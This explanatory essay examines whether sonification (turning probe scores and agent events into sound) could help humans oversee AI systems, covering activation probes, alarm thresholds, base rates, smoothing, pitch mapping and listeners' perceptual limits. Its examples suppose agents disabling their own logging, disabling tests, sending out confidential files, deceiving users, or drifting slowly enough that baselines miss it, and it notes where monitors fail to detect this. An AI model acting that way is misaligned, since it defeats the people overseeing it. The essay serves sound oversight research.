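# Could sonification help people monitor AI systems in real time?

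## What is sonification, and what would it monitor in an AI system?

Sonification is the systematic, reproducible conversion of data into sound, usually without speech. A Geiger counter clicks faster as radiation rises. A pulse oximeter in an operating theatre emits a tone that changes with the oxygen level in the patient's blood, so staff can hear a fall while looking at something else. Engineers have also tried sonifying factory processes, computer networks and share prices. The question here is whether an overseer, the person responsible for noticing and acting on an AI system's bad behaviour, could follow the system by ear, and whether this would be better than watching a screen.

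Many machines make useful but unplanned noise. *Theory of Sonification* (Walker and Nees, 2011) calls these incidental sounds and gives the example of a car engine. Software makes almost none, so an AI model helping someone break into a bank sounds the same as one correcting a student's essay. A designer therefore has to create any sound an overseer hears and decide what it represents.

### Sonification, alarms and speech

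The usual definition comes from Kramer, Walker and colleagues (2010), in *Sonification Report*, a review for the US National Science Foundation that grew out of a 1997 meeting. It defines sonification as "the use of nonspeech audio to convey information". Hermann (2008), in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Sonification and Auditory Display*, set stricter terms. On that account a technique that turns data into sound is sonification only if it meets four conditions:

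- The sound reflects objective properties of the data, or relations in it.
- A precise rule fixes how the data change the sound.
- The same data, with the same actions by the user, always give structurally the same sound.
- The system can take other data, and can take the same data again.

Music improvised in a sad mood fails the last condition, repeatability, because nobody can input the same mood twice. Repeatability is useful for oversight because an overseer who hears something odd can replay the log, and a colleague can check whether the oddity is in the data or the first listener imagined it.

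Auditory display is a broader term than sonification and covers any interface that conveys information by sound. The usual definition of sonification excludes speech, so a synthetic voice that reads out "file deleted" is an auditory display but not a sonification. Some researchers object to this exclusion. In *The sound of science*, Bornmann (2024) reports their argument that charts are allowed to include words and numbers, and that speech can give exact quantities that are hard to judge from a tone.

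Alarms are auditory displays too, but they carry very little information. Walker and Nees point out that a doorbell does not indicate who is at the door, and that a fire alarm warns people to leave without indicating where the fire is or how big it is. An alarm is also silent until something crosses a threshold, whereas a continuous sonification plays even when nothing is wrong, and the listener gradually learns what normal sounds like. The distinction between alarms and sonifications is not strict, since Hermann's conditions for sonification admit even a single symbolic sound, as the extreme case of a data set with one item.

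### Four ways to turn data into sound

*Audification* plays a data series directly as a sound wave, usually sped up into the audible range. Earthquake recordings are the standard example, because the ground moves too slowly to be heard at normal speed. Walker and Nees cite work in which audification helped people sort seismic events with over 90% accuracy.

*Parameter mapping* uses each data value to set a property of a sound, such as pitch, loudness or tempo. The pulse oximeter works this way, and Bornmann describes parameter mapping as the predominant technique today. Quantities suit properties that people hear as a scale, such as pitch, while categories suit timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin. Walker and Nees also warn that designers must first reduce the data to a few dimensions, or nobody will be able to understand the result.

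*Event-based sounds* play when something happens. A Geiger counter clicks each time it detects a particle, though people listen to the rate of clicking, so it also conveys a quantity. *Sonification of Network Traffic Flow for Monitoring and Situational Awareness* (Debashi and Vickers, 2017) presents a more elaborate example, SoNSTAR, built for people who run computer networks. Particular combinations of traffic features trigger recorded sounds, which together make up a forest soundscape. Birdsong and a light breeze can stand for ordinary traffic, and thunder or a predator for something abnormal.

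*Model-based sonification* uses the data to build an instrument that the user plays, so there is no sound until the user acts. In parameter mapping, by contrast, the data play the instrument, as Hermann puts it. One of his examples of sonification in general comes close to the model-based kind: someone strikes a bottle standing in the rain with a spoon once a minute, and the note depends on how much rain has fallen. Because the user has to act, the technique seems better suited to examining a run that someone already suspects than to monitoring in the background. Still, *Sonification for Process Monitoring*, Vickers's chapter in the same 2011 handbook as Walker and Nees's, lists it among the techniques worth exploring for live data, and a program could strike the instrument at regular intervals.

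### How closely does the listener have to listen?

Vickers's chapter also sorts monitoring by how much attention it takes. In *direct* monitoring, a person attends to the system and notes its state. In *peripheral* monitoring, the person is mainly busy with something else and turns to the system occasionally, either by choice or because an exceptional event in it interrupts them. *Serendipitous-peripheral* monitoring is similar, except that the information is welcome but not needed, as when someone hears noise in the corridor and gathers that a meeting has ended.

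Vickers, Laing and colleagues (2014) applied this scheme to network administrators in *Sonification Aesthetics and Listening for Network Situational Awareness*. They argued that most people who try to watch complex visual feeds alongside other work soon become less effective, and that sound would let them monitor as a secondary task. Security staff described a similar problem in interviews for *Sonification in security operations centres* (2018). One complained that once they start researching something interesting, "you're no longer monitoring", and another liked the idea of listening in the background instead of "having to keep looking up". Staff also worried that the listening and their main job would interfere with each other. These are opinions about a possible tool, and the interviews did not test anyone's performance with it.

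The serendipitous mode, in which noticing something is a bonus, does not suit an overseer, whose job is to catch misconduct. That leaves direct and peripheral monitoring. Dashboards, which visually display a system's current and recent state, already serve direct monitoring reasonably well, so sound has the most to offer in peripheral monitoring.

Walker and Nees cite a description of monitoring as "template matching", in which the listener knows the sound in advance and only has to recognise it, as with a ringing telephone. Exploring data by ear is harder because there is no catalogue of known sounds. An overseer would probably have to do some of both. A designer can assign a sound to an agent's attempt to switch off its own logging. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought of would have no assigned sound, so the overseer could notice it only as a departure from the usual.

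### Activations, probes and agent events

An AI system produces two main kinds of data that could be turned into sound, one from inside the model and one from the system's actions.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token by passing long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. There are a great many activations, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model is, for example, deceiving a user.

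A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one such property from the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the basic recipe. Researchers collect texts with labels, for instance "violent" and "not violent", run them through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit a logistic regression to them. The result is a formula:

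p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights (one for each activation), b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe reduces thousands of activations to one number, p, which estimates the probability that the property is present.

Newer probes are more complicated but produce the same sort of output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to detect harmful hacking. It has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, which makes it tiny compared with the model it monitors. It gives a new score at every token, taking earlier tokens into account. In one example, the score starts near zero and climbs as a harmful request unfolds, until it passes the alert threshold. Parameter mapping can handle a single number like this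 that rises and falls many times a second.

Probes take little extra compute, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they easily become unreliable when the inputs change. For example, probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to very long ones. A sound driven by a probe would reproduce the probe's mistakes.

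*Agent events* are the logged actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They include tool calls, file edits, errors and requests for approval. They are fewer than activations and much easier to understand, since each is a specific action at a specific time. Engineers call the full record of a run a trace. In the data that Alfano and colleagues used, traces also include the user's requests, the model's written reasoning and the tools' output.

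Other software currently does most of the monitoring of AI systems. An *automatic monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that scores activations or agent events and flags suspicious ones. It may be a probe or a slower, more expensive second language model that reads the text going in and out. Alfano and colleagues note that developers often pair the two, with the language model as a more accurate second stage. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) introduces an open-source library that runs probes while a model generates text and can stop a request before the next token.

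*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes what an operator deploys as a score with a threshold, where a score above the threshold may stop the run, escalate the case, or call in a human. The overseer therefore gets involved only after the software has scored the traffic and flagged something. Sonification could change this by letting the overseer hear the flags without watching a queue, or hear the underlying scores and events, including those that never reached the threshold.

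### Hits, misses and false alarms

The same four quantities describe how well monitoring works, whether the monitor is a program or a person with headphones. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a week, and 20 of those runs involve real misconduct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misconduct | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Normal | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
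| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real anomalies that the monitor detects (18 of 20, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of normal cases that it does not flag (9,481 of 9,980, or 95%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies (18 of 517, or about 3.5%). The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real anomalies (20 of 10,000, or 0.2%).

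The monitor looks good on sensitivity and specificity, and yet about 28 of every 29 flags are false. The low base rate is responsible, as the formula for precision makes clear:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If one run in ten involved misconduct, the same monitor would have a precision of 67%. This matters for sonification experiments because listeners who do well in a laboratory test with an anomaly in every third recording may still raise mostly false alarms in a job where anomalies are rare.

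It also matters whether specificity is measured per check or per task, because a specificity that sounds acceptable for one check can be far too low to be useful for a whole task. Gao considers a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless checks. If a harmless task goes through ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With twenty checks, it is 64.2%.

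A continuous sound seems to avoid this problem only partly. Walker and Nees mention an argument from research on medical alarms that continuous sound avoids it by needing no threshold, and they add that the idea needs more study. The designer no longer has to choose a threshold, but the listener still has to decide when the sound is strange enough to act on, and that unwritten threshold may drift over an afternoon. Listeners therefore have a sensitivity and a specificity, like any other monitor, and an experimenter can measure both.

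### Two hopes

The case for listening rests on two claims that Kramer and colleagues make about hearing. First, the ear is good at detecting patterns in time. People readily tell regular events from irregular ones and notice small changes in the frequency of a steady tone, so a brief disturbance that blurs on a screen may be easy to hear. Second, listening leaves the eyes free, because a listener does not have to face the source of a sound.

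For AI oversight, both are hypotheses. The first helps only if misconduct produces a pattern over time. A probe score that climbs during a request is one such pattern, and an agent retrying a forbidden command forty times is another. An agent that sends a single email with a confidential file attached may not produce one, because the harm is in the content and the timing is ordinary. Sound may leave the overseer's eyes free, but the second hypothesis also requires the overseer to have enough attention left to take in the sound while reading or writing something else. Walker and Nees found surprisingly few studies of people using sonifications alongside a second task. Debashi and Vickers, who favour sonification for networks, cite an experiment in which it did not improve operators' detection of cyber attacks. They suggest that the design was at fault and that malicious traffic should have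 sounded different from normal traffic. They may be right, but that design requires a system that can already distinguish the two.

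## How would activations and agent events be turned into sound?

To turn a running model into sound, a designer chooses a signal, reduces it to a few numbers, smooths and scales them, maps them to properties of sound, and plays the result. Activations need all of these steps, mainly because there are so many of them, but agent events are already few and separate, so they need less processing.

### Too many numbers to play

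Researchers who monitor activations usually read the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that each layer of a language model takes as input and then adds to. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded it twice in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each reading held 4,096 numbers, so a single token produced 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, that comes to about 13 million numbers a second. This is roughly 150 times too fast to play as stereo CD audio, which has 88,200 samples a second, and a larger model would produce still more.

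Many of these numbers are nearly redundant. Fernando and Guitchounts found correlations above 0.8 between consecutive readings, even in the early layers. But a designer who kept only one of the 64 readings would still have 204,800 numbers a second, more than twice the CD rate.

Audification of a single number has the opposite problem, because the signal is too slow. One entry in the residual stream changes 50 times a second, so it cannot contain frequencies above 25 Hz, which is close to the lower limit of hearing. Listeners would have to speed it up, which works only for a recording. At the CD rate of 44,100 values a second, a minute of the model's writing would last 0.07 seconds.

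Playing raw data faster or slower may not make it more informative. Roddy (2026), in *Sonifying I2S Transport Signals to Detect Transmission Faults*, designed a way to turn the digital signals that carry audio between chips almost directly into sound, and measured by computer, without testing listeners, whether different faults produced different sounds. Playing the signals faster or slower changed the sounds but did not make the types of fault meaningfully easier to separate. Using the two stereo channels to present the timing signals together with the data helped modestly but consistently.

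The designer also needs access to the activations, which a developer has. Khatri's library, for instance, can run code at every generated token, or at every tenth one, and that code could pass a number to a synthesizer. The library also runs a closing routine exactly once per request, even after an abort, so the display could play a sound when a run ends instead of going quiet.

A company that rents a model over the internet usually sees only text, not activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, suggests a workaround. It took records of Gemini agents' actions, replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's activations. The probes could still detect falsification. Sound made this way would reflect how the second model processes the record, so listeners would miss anything that happened inside the first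 model without affecting the record.

### Reducing the activations

*Using growth transform dynamical systems for spatio-temporal data sonification* (Chatterjee and Chakrabartty, 2021) describes two standard ways to sonify data with many dimensions. A designer can play only some of the variables, or train a model on the data and play the model's output.

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) has a very simple example of picking variables, although its purpose was statistical and nobody listened to the result. The researchers treated activations like brain-wave recordings, picking 32 channels at random from each of four layers and following those 128 numbers from token to token. A listener might learn how 128 random channels usually sound together, but would not know what a change in one of them meant. Parameter mapping also suits only a few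 dimensions, and *Mapping as Conceptual Framing in Parameter Mapping Sonification* adds that it can work quite well when these vary independently and each controls a different property of the sound. Designers have tried many more dimensions, including in a melanoma display that drew on 1,024 nodes of a neural network.

It would be better to use numbers that mean something. This is hard when a single neuron responds to unrelated things, as one neuron in an image model did to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to convert the activations into features that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this step is mostly unnecessary and that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works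 at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim.

A sonification needs only a handful of good features, so it could work whichever view of neurons in general is right. But it discards everything outside those features. If a designer picks features for deception, hacking and flattery, and the model does some other kind of harm, the display may sound normal.

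A probe score is a more drastic reduction, because it keeps only one number for one property. *AgentDecept* reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its falsification probe, which means that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97.9% of the time. Yet the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold let 2% of neutral turns raise a false alarm, and only 18.9% when it let 1% do so. If the score set the pitch of a tone, most of the falsifying runs would never rise above a pitch that one neutral turn in a hundred also reaches. A listener might hear a pattern below the threshold, such as a slow climb, but the benchmark gives no reason to assume that one exists.

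A designer could also average the activations from many ordinary runs and measure how far the current activations are from that average. This could detect misconduct that nobody has thought of, which neither a probe nor a list of features is built to do. But the measurement leaves out direction, so an agent that begins to commit fraud may produce the same reading as one that begins to write in Welsh.

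*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a related method that compares a text's activations with the average activations for different classes of text. Across 20 domains, the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the tokens, and hardly at all on how they computed the averages or on small changes in where they read the activations within the layer. Using only the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum over tokens and 0.853 for averaging over all of them. This is awkward for a live display, which has no last token until the response is over. Until then, it has to treat each new token as the last one for a fiftieth of a second, even in the middle of a sentence.

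Entropy needs no labelled examples and no extra training. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, take the activations after each layer and feed them into the model's own final step, which normally converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. They then compute the entropy of the prediction:

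H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 when one token has all the probability and 3 when it is split equally among eight tokens. A rise in entropy from one layer to the next usually means that probability has spread over more tokens, and a fall usually means that it has concentrated on fewer. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping one entropy value per layer would reduce the original 262,144 numbers per token to 32.

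These numbers still contain much information about what the model is doing. Ali and colleagues had models continue a story, count its words or extract its main idea. A simple classifier could distinguish the three tasks from the entropy alone, with scores between 94.8 and 98.4 on a scale where 50 is guessing. It could also distinguish poems, scientific texts and chat logs. This sensitivity is useful to an overseer, but if a harmless switch from prose to poetry changes the sound, the listener has to learn to ignore that change.

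Entropy also doesn't show which tokens a model is likely to write. It is zero whether the model assigns all its probability to "delete" or to "keep". Ali and colleagues did not test whether entropy reveals misconduct, though they cite a study that used similar measures to distinguish truthful from deceptive text under explicit instruction.

None of these reductions is enough for oversight on its own. A sensible first design would probably use one or two probe scores for known kinds of misconduct and the distance from ordinary runs for everything else. This would produce at most three numbers per token, or 150 a second, which is few enough to turn into sound.

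### Layers have no tempo

The designer also has to decide when each number is heard. Tokens come one after another, but the layers have no timing that a listener could use. At 50 tokens a second, a 32-layer model spends 20 milliseconds on each token, or about 0.6 milliseconds per layer, which is too fast for anyone to hear 32 sounds in order. Fernando and Guitchounts analyse the layers as if they were steps in time, which is useful for mathematics but doesn't determine how fast to play them.

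So the designer must invent one. The designer could play all the layers together as a chord, giving each layer its own pitch and using its entropy to set its loudness, or play them one after another, like a run on a piano. If each layer gets 50 milliseconds, the run takes 1.6 seconds. The model writes 80 tokens in that time, so the display can play only one token in 80, and a listener would probably miss a brief lapse.

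A display that plays one note per token would slow down when the server is busy, even if the model's behaviour had not changed. Models also process the user's whole prompt more or less at once, so hundreds of scores may arrive together before the first word of the answer. The designer can leave these scores out, play only their maximum, or spread them over a second or two.

### Smoothing

Probe scores vary sharply from one token to the next. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes that can score every token, and displays the scores as a heatmap over the text. A reader can see that a brightly coloured word is harmless and move on, but a listener would hear a squeak without knowing which word caused it. Smoothing the scores removes the squeaks, but it can also remove the event that the overseer is listening for.

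A worked example shows how much. Suppose a probe gives a score s between 0 and 1, and the score sets the frequency of a tone:

f = 220 × 2^(2s) Hz

A score of 0 gives a tone of 220 Hz, the A below middle C, and a score of 1 gives 880 Hz, two octaves higher. Scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give 311, 440 and 622 Hz. Any increase of 0.25 raises the tone by six semitones, where a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys.

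The usual way to smooth a live signal is an *exponential moving average*. At each token the program computes

new average = 0.1 × current score + 0.9 × old average

If the score has been 0 for a while, jumps to 1 for one token, and drops back, the unsmoothed tone leaps two octaves. With smoothing, the average reaches only 0.1, so the tone rises from 220 to about 253 Hz, or 2.4 semitones, and then sinks back. The table compares smoothing with other treatments and gives the effect of a score that stays at 1 for one second, or 50 tokens.

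| Treatment | Rise after a one-token jump (semitones) | Rise after one second at 1 (semitones) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No smoothing | 24 | 24 |
| Moving average, weight 0.1 | 2.4 | 23.9 |
| Moving average, weight 0.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Maximum of the last 25 tokens | 24 | 24 |
| Average of a 1,000-token response | 0.02 | 1.2 |

The moving average with a weight of 0.1 separates a blip from a sustained change well and adds little delay. After a lasting jump, it covers half the distance in seven tokens, about a seventh of a second. But if misconduct shows up in one decisive token, this average nearly hides it. Holding the maximum turns that one-token jump into a high note lasting half a second, which anyone would notice, but a meaningless spike produces the same note. If one token in a thousand spikes by chance, the listener hears a false spike every 20 seconds on average.

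The maximum should also expire. If the display holds the highest score since the start of the run, the tone can never fall, so long runs sound suspicious simply because they are long.

Designers of automatic monitors face the same choice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists six ways to turn token scores into a verdict, including the mean, the maximum, and the maximum of a rolling mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes taking the maximum, over the whole text, of a moving average with a weight of 0.5. An automatic monitor has to produce one verdict per text, but a sonification can keep two versions of the signal, with a continuous tone that follows the moving average and a short, separate sound for each spike. The listener could then hear whether the spikes are isolated or clustered, but would still hear the false spike every 20 seconds.

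### Scaling

The pitch formula takes a signal that runs from 0 to 1. Probe scores can fit this range, but distances have no fixed upper limit and entropies have a different one, so the designer has to choose which values get the lowest and highest notes.

*Evaluating the efficacy of sonification for signal detection* (2022) turned the brightness of stars into pitch, scaling each recording so that its dimmest point played at 440 Hz and its brightest at 880 Hz. This works for a finished recording, but during a live run nobody knows yet what the highest value will be. Scaling each run this way also exaggerates small changes. A probe score that varied harmlessly between 0.01 and 0.03 would sweep through the full octave, just like one that went from 0 to 1.

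The study with 128 random channels scaled them as researchers scale brain recordings, by subtracting each channel's average over the run and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. This stops the most variable channels from dominating. But it also deliberately removes the absolute level, which may be what matters to an overseer. A model that deceived its user throughout the run could sound unremarkable, because its deception score would always be close to its own average.

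A live version would have to use a running average, say over the last hour, which has a similar weakness. If an agent's conduct gets worse slowly enough, the average follows it and the sound stays the same. Taking the average and the spread from a stored set of ordinary runs seems safer, but the developer would need to record a new set whenever the model or its work changed.

Layers need scaling too. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations grow as they pass through the model, so in a display that played their raw size, the late layers would drown out the early ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, has a correction that a designer could copy. It reads six layers, and its linear probe computes for each

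s = w · h / κ + b

Here w, h and b are the weights, activations and constant from the basic probe formula, and κ is the typical size of the activations in that layer, measured on 512 training examples. Because κ is fixed in advance, an unusually large activation still stands out.

If a probe's estimate of misconduct rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, an overseer might well want to know, but the pitch formula above raises the tone by only about a fifth of a semitone. The designer can replace the probability p in the formula with the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the two octaves cover natural log odds from −7 to 7, the same rise in the estimate raises the tone by about four semitones. However, changes in the middle of the probability range then affect the pitch less, and the tone moves around more when nothing is wrong.

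### Choosing the property of sound

Designers usually use pitch to represent a quantity. *Accessible Fine-grained Data Representation via Spatial Audio* (2026) notes that loudness has lower resolution than pitch and suffers from background noise, and that designers typically use tempo to convey urgency. Fan, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Slope and Acceleration*, add that people remember loudness poorly and that it depends on the playback equipment. If loudness signaled an alarm, an overseer who turned down the volume would also make the alarm harder to notice.

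The formula uses a power of 2 because equal ratios of frequency sound roughly like equal steps in pitch. The star study used a linear rule instead, which makes the same change in the data sound bigger at the low end. For example, 660 Hz is halfway between 440 and 880 Hz, but it is seven semitones above the bottom and five below the top. The distortion is small over one octave and grows with the range.

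Designers also need to decide whether a higher value should produce a higher or lower tone. Fan and colleagues note that most languages describe pitch as high or low, so a higher tone usually suits a higher value, but larger or heavier things can suit lower tones. A higher tone is probably the natural choice for greater suspicion. This is a guess, and *Universal Design of Auditory Graphs* (2010) cautions against trusting a mapping just because it seems intuitive to the designer.

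Sounds that carry different signals should not interfere with each other. *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) describes a display for remote operators of robot teams in hazardous places. Radiation is the main hazard, so it controls the most noticeable property, the pitch of a pure tone, over a range of two octaves. Temperature controls brightness (how sharp or dull a sound is), and distance controls loudness. The temperature sound stays on fixed low notes, at 55 and 110 Hz, to keep it separate from the radiation tone. An overseer's display could follow the same plan, with the deception score controlling the pitch of a pure tone and the distance from ordinary runs controlling the brightness of a low hum.

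### Sounds for agent events

Agent events are categories, so they suit short sounds with different timbres. The designer has to write a list that assigns a sound to each kind of action. A simple one might look like this:

| Event | Sound |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Quiet click |
| Editing a file | Wooden tap, longer for larger edits |
| Error | Short, low buzz |
| Request for approval | Two rising notes, repeated until someone answers |
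| Change to logging or permissions | Bell that nothing else uses |

An agent may read hundreds of files in an hour, so common events like these get quiet sounds, while rare and serious events get sounds that stand out. The tap's length can stay within a modest range. In a review that *The Ballad of the Bots* relies on, more than half of the studies that used duration kept it between 0.1 and 2 seconds.

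The event sounds can play over a continuous tone. *Mapping as Conceptual Framing* describes a well-known sonification of the first year of the Iraq war in which military and civilian deaths are short sounds with different timbres, and the price of oil changes the pitch of a continuous tone. With an agent, the clicks and taps would play over the probe's tone, so the overseer might hear the tone rise just before a burst of edits. Roddy's result with two stereo channels is a small reason to try putting the events in one ear and the tone in the other.

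The hard part is classifying the events. Many agents have a general tool for running commands, which they can use to list a folder, delete a database or send a file to a stranger. If the sound depends only on the tool's name, all three sound alike. The sonification program therefore has to examine the command itself, and even that can miss a harmful action if the agent writes a harmless-looking script and runs it later. Edits to code raise the same problem, because an automatic monitor must judge what an edit does before the program can give one sound to fixing a bug and another to disabling the test for it.

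### Playing the result

At 50 tokens a second, a synthesizer can play a note for every token, but each note would last only 20 milliseconds, and a listener gets little from notes that short. The star study used notes of 0.2 seconds, which would each span ten tokens at that rate. The designer must either combine the ten tokens, again choosing between their average and maximum, or let the tone glide continuously.

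Fan and colleagues tested a program that played a note each time the pitch had moved by one semitone, so the notes came faster when the value changed faster. They compared this with notes at regular intervals and with a continuous glide, asking people to judge whether a curve was speeding up or slowing down. With the new method, people could detect acceleration more than 13 times finer than with the others. Participants also commonly preferred it and found it less effortful.

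With the formula above, a score that climbs from 0.25 to 0.75 passes through 12 semitones. A six-second climb produces two notes a second, and a two-second climb produces six. This mapping seems well suited to a probe score that rises as a harmful request unfolds. But the participants were listening attentively to short, smooth curves, and real scores are jagged. A score that fluctuated around the boundary between two semitones would trigger a stream of notes, so the program would need to smooth the score first or ignore small reversals.

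With this method, a constant score and a broken connection both produce silence. A continuous tone has a similar weakness, since it may hold the last value it received after the connection breaks. Either way, the display needs a regular sign that data are still arriving, such as a faint tick every few seconds.

Loudness needs correcting as well, because the ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than others. If the synthesizer plays every pitch with the same physical strength, a rising score will also seem to get louder or softer. Fan and colleagues adjusted their tones with a standard equal-loudness curve. They also kept the tones between about 196 and 1,319 Hz for clarity and comfort, a range that includes the two octaves in the example.

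Comfort matters for a sound that somebody may hear all day, but a more comfortable sound can be harder to interpret accurately. *Singing Materials* (2026) compared three ways to sonify the vibrations of atoms in solids. Listeners made the most accurate judgements with the version that stayed closest to the data, but they generally found it less comfortable. One participant called its high whistling tones "quite harsh". The more musical versions were more pleasant but conveyed differences in mass less well.

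### Are there any rules?

Much of the above is judgement. In *Eight components of a design theory of sonification*, Michael Nees argues that a lack of theory still holds the field back after more than 25 years of intensive work. People have still proposed many general guidelines. ICAD's *Program* (2026), from the International Conference on Auditory Display, lists two papers for 28 July on design rules. In one, Nees and Alida Smith systematically and critically review the proposed guidelines. In the other, Tong Yu and Lantian Zhang look for the optimal pitch mapping "under Just-Noticeable Difference Constraints".

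A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect. *The Human Auditory System and Audio* (2023) puts it at about 3 cents (hundredths of a semitone) for pure tones near 2,000 Hz, where hearing is keenest. Two octaves contain 2,400 cents, so the formula above offers at most 800 distinguishable steps, and fewer in practice because all its tones are below 2,000 Hz. A change in the score of less than about 0.00125 would be inaudible. This rules out one option in the smoothing table. If the display plays the average of a 1,000-token response, a single token that jumps from 0 to 1 raises the tone by 2.4 cents, which nobody is likely to hear.

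The constraint is much tighter if the designer rounds every pitch to the nearest semitone, as many do because musical scales are familiar. That leaves only 25 notes, so scores of 0.50 and 0.52 sound identical. The designer can assign more of the notes to scores where an overseer would have to decide whether to intervene, but this leaves fewer for the rest of the range.

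## How much can a listener take in, and for how long?

At best, people can tell apart two tones that differ by a few hundredths of a semitone. They are much worse at naming a tone with nothing to compare it with, a task psychologists call *absolute identification*. Most people can do this reliably with only about six pitches.

### Reading a value from one sound

The figure of six comes from experiments by the psychologist Irwin Pollack in the early 1950s. Listeners heard one tone at a time from a numbered set and gave its number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. As the set grew, the information conveyed by each answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is enough to distinguish roughly six tones (2^2.5 ≈ 6). Identifying 14 tones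 perfectly would have conveyed log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits per answer.

Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, listeners' performance barely changed. Someone who can identify five high tones in one test and five low tones in another still can't identify all ten once they are mixed. A few people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 notes, but they are too rare to rely on for monitoring.

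The probe's tone in the earlier example had up to 800 distinguishable steps, so an overseer who is already listening might hear a very small change in the score. But an overseer who has just returned from a break has no recent tone for comparison, and can place the score only within about a sixth of the scale.

Sándor and Lane, in *Sonification of Absolute Values with Single and Multiple Dimensions*, tested how well people read numbers by ear, and the results were worse still. They asked 48 students to identify values from 1 to 50. One group heard three piano notes. The outer notes marked the ends of the scale, and the pitch of the middle note gave the value, at one semitone per unit. A second group heard three notes of the same pitch, and the delay before the middle note gave the value. A third group got both cues.

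| Cue | Exactly right | Within 6 units | Distinct values at 90% accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pitch | 9% | 74% | 2.5 |
| Timing | 18% | 91% | 4.3 |
| Both | 14% | 80% | 2.8 |

Nine out of ten of the pitch group's answers were within ten units of the correct value, or a fifth of the scale. If the pitch represented a probe score from 0 to 1, a listener with that margin could place a score of 0.5 only between 0.3 and 0.7. The group heard both ends of the scale every time, which a live display would probably not play.

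Timing worked better than pitch, and adding pitch to timing made people less accurate. Fan and colleagues also found that listeners judged acceleration best from the timing of notes. A likely reason, given in Brosowsky's *Sonification and augmented cognition*, is that people can separate two clicks only about five milliseconds apart, whereas the eye needs 35 to 40 milliseconds between events. But a value coded as a delay takes time to play. The highest values in Sándor and Lane's test needed a delay of about three seconds, during which a model writing 50 tokens a second would produce another 150.

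Gregory Kramer, a pioneer of the field, thought that worries about reading exact values were mostly irrelevant. In *Pitch and Sonification*, a message to a mailing list, Kramer (1993) argued that most sonifications are about relationships and trends, but suspected that some tasks were exceptions. Overseeing AI systems seems to be a partial exception, because although a climbing score is a trend, the decision to stop an agent usually depends on whether the score has passed some limit.

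People are far better at comparing two tones than at identifying one on its own, so the designer can periodically play a fixed reference tone that marks the limit. The overseer then only has to judge whether the current tone is higher or lower. *Representation of negative numbers* notes that adding this kind of context has helped people use auditory graphs.

### Loudness changes pitch, and "up" is ambiguous

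People don't hear pitch and loudness independently. Neuhoff, Kramer and Wayand studied this with stock-market data, using pitch for price and loudness for trading volume. A change in pitch tends to sound larger when loudness changes in the same direction, so a listener may overestimate a rise in price because more shares changed hands. Neuhoff (2019), in *Is Sonification Doomed to Fail?*, reviews evidence of many such interactions and recommends that designers largely abandon mappings that use simple properties like pitch and loudness. Pitch and timbre also interfere with each other. In experiments where people had to sort sounds quickly by one of them, they did worse when the other varied too.

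One tone should therefore not carry two different signals to an overseer. If the deception score set the tone's pitch and the distance from ordinary runs set its loudness, the same deception score might sound more worrying during an unusual but harmless task. Separate sounds, like the pure tone and low hum suggested earlier, may interfere less. The interaction can be useful when pitch and loudness represent the same number, because they reinforce each other.

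Neuhoff reports that people hear a rise in pitch, loudness or tempo as larger than an equal fall. When a score jumps and then returns to normal, a listener might therefore think it is still raised. This error is fairly safe for an overseer, but over a long session it could make a stable system seem to be getting worse.

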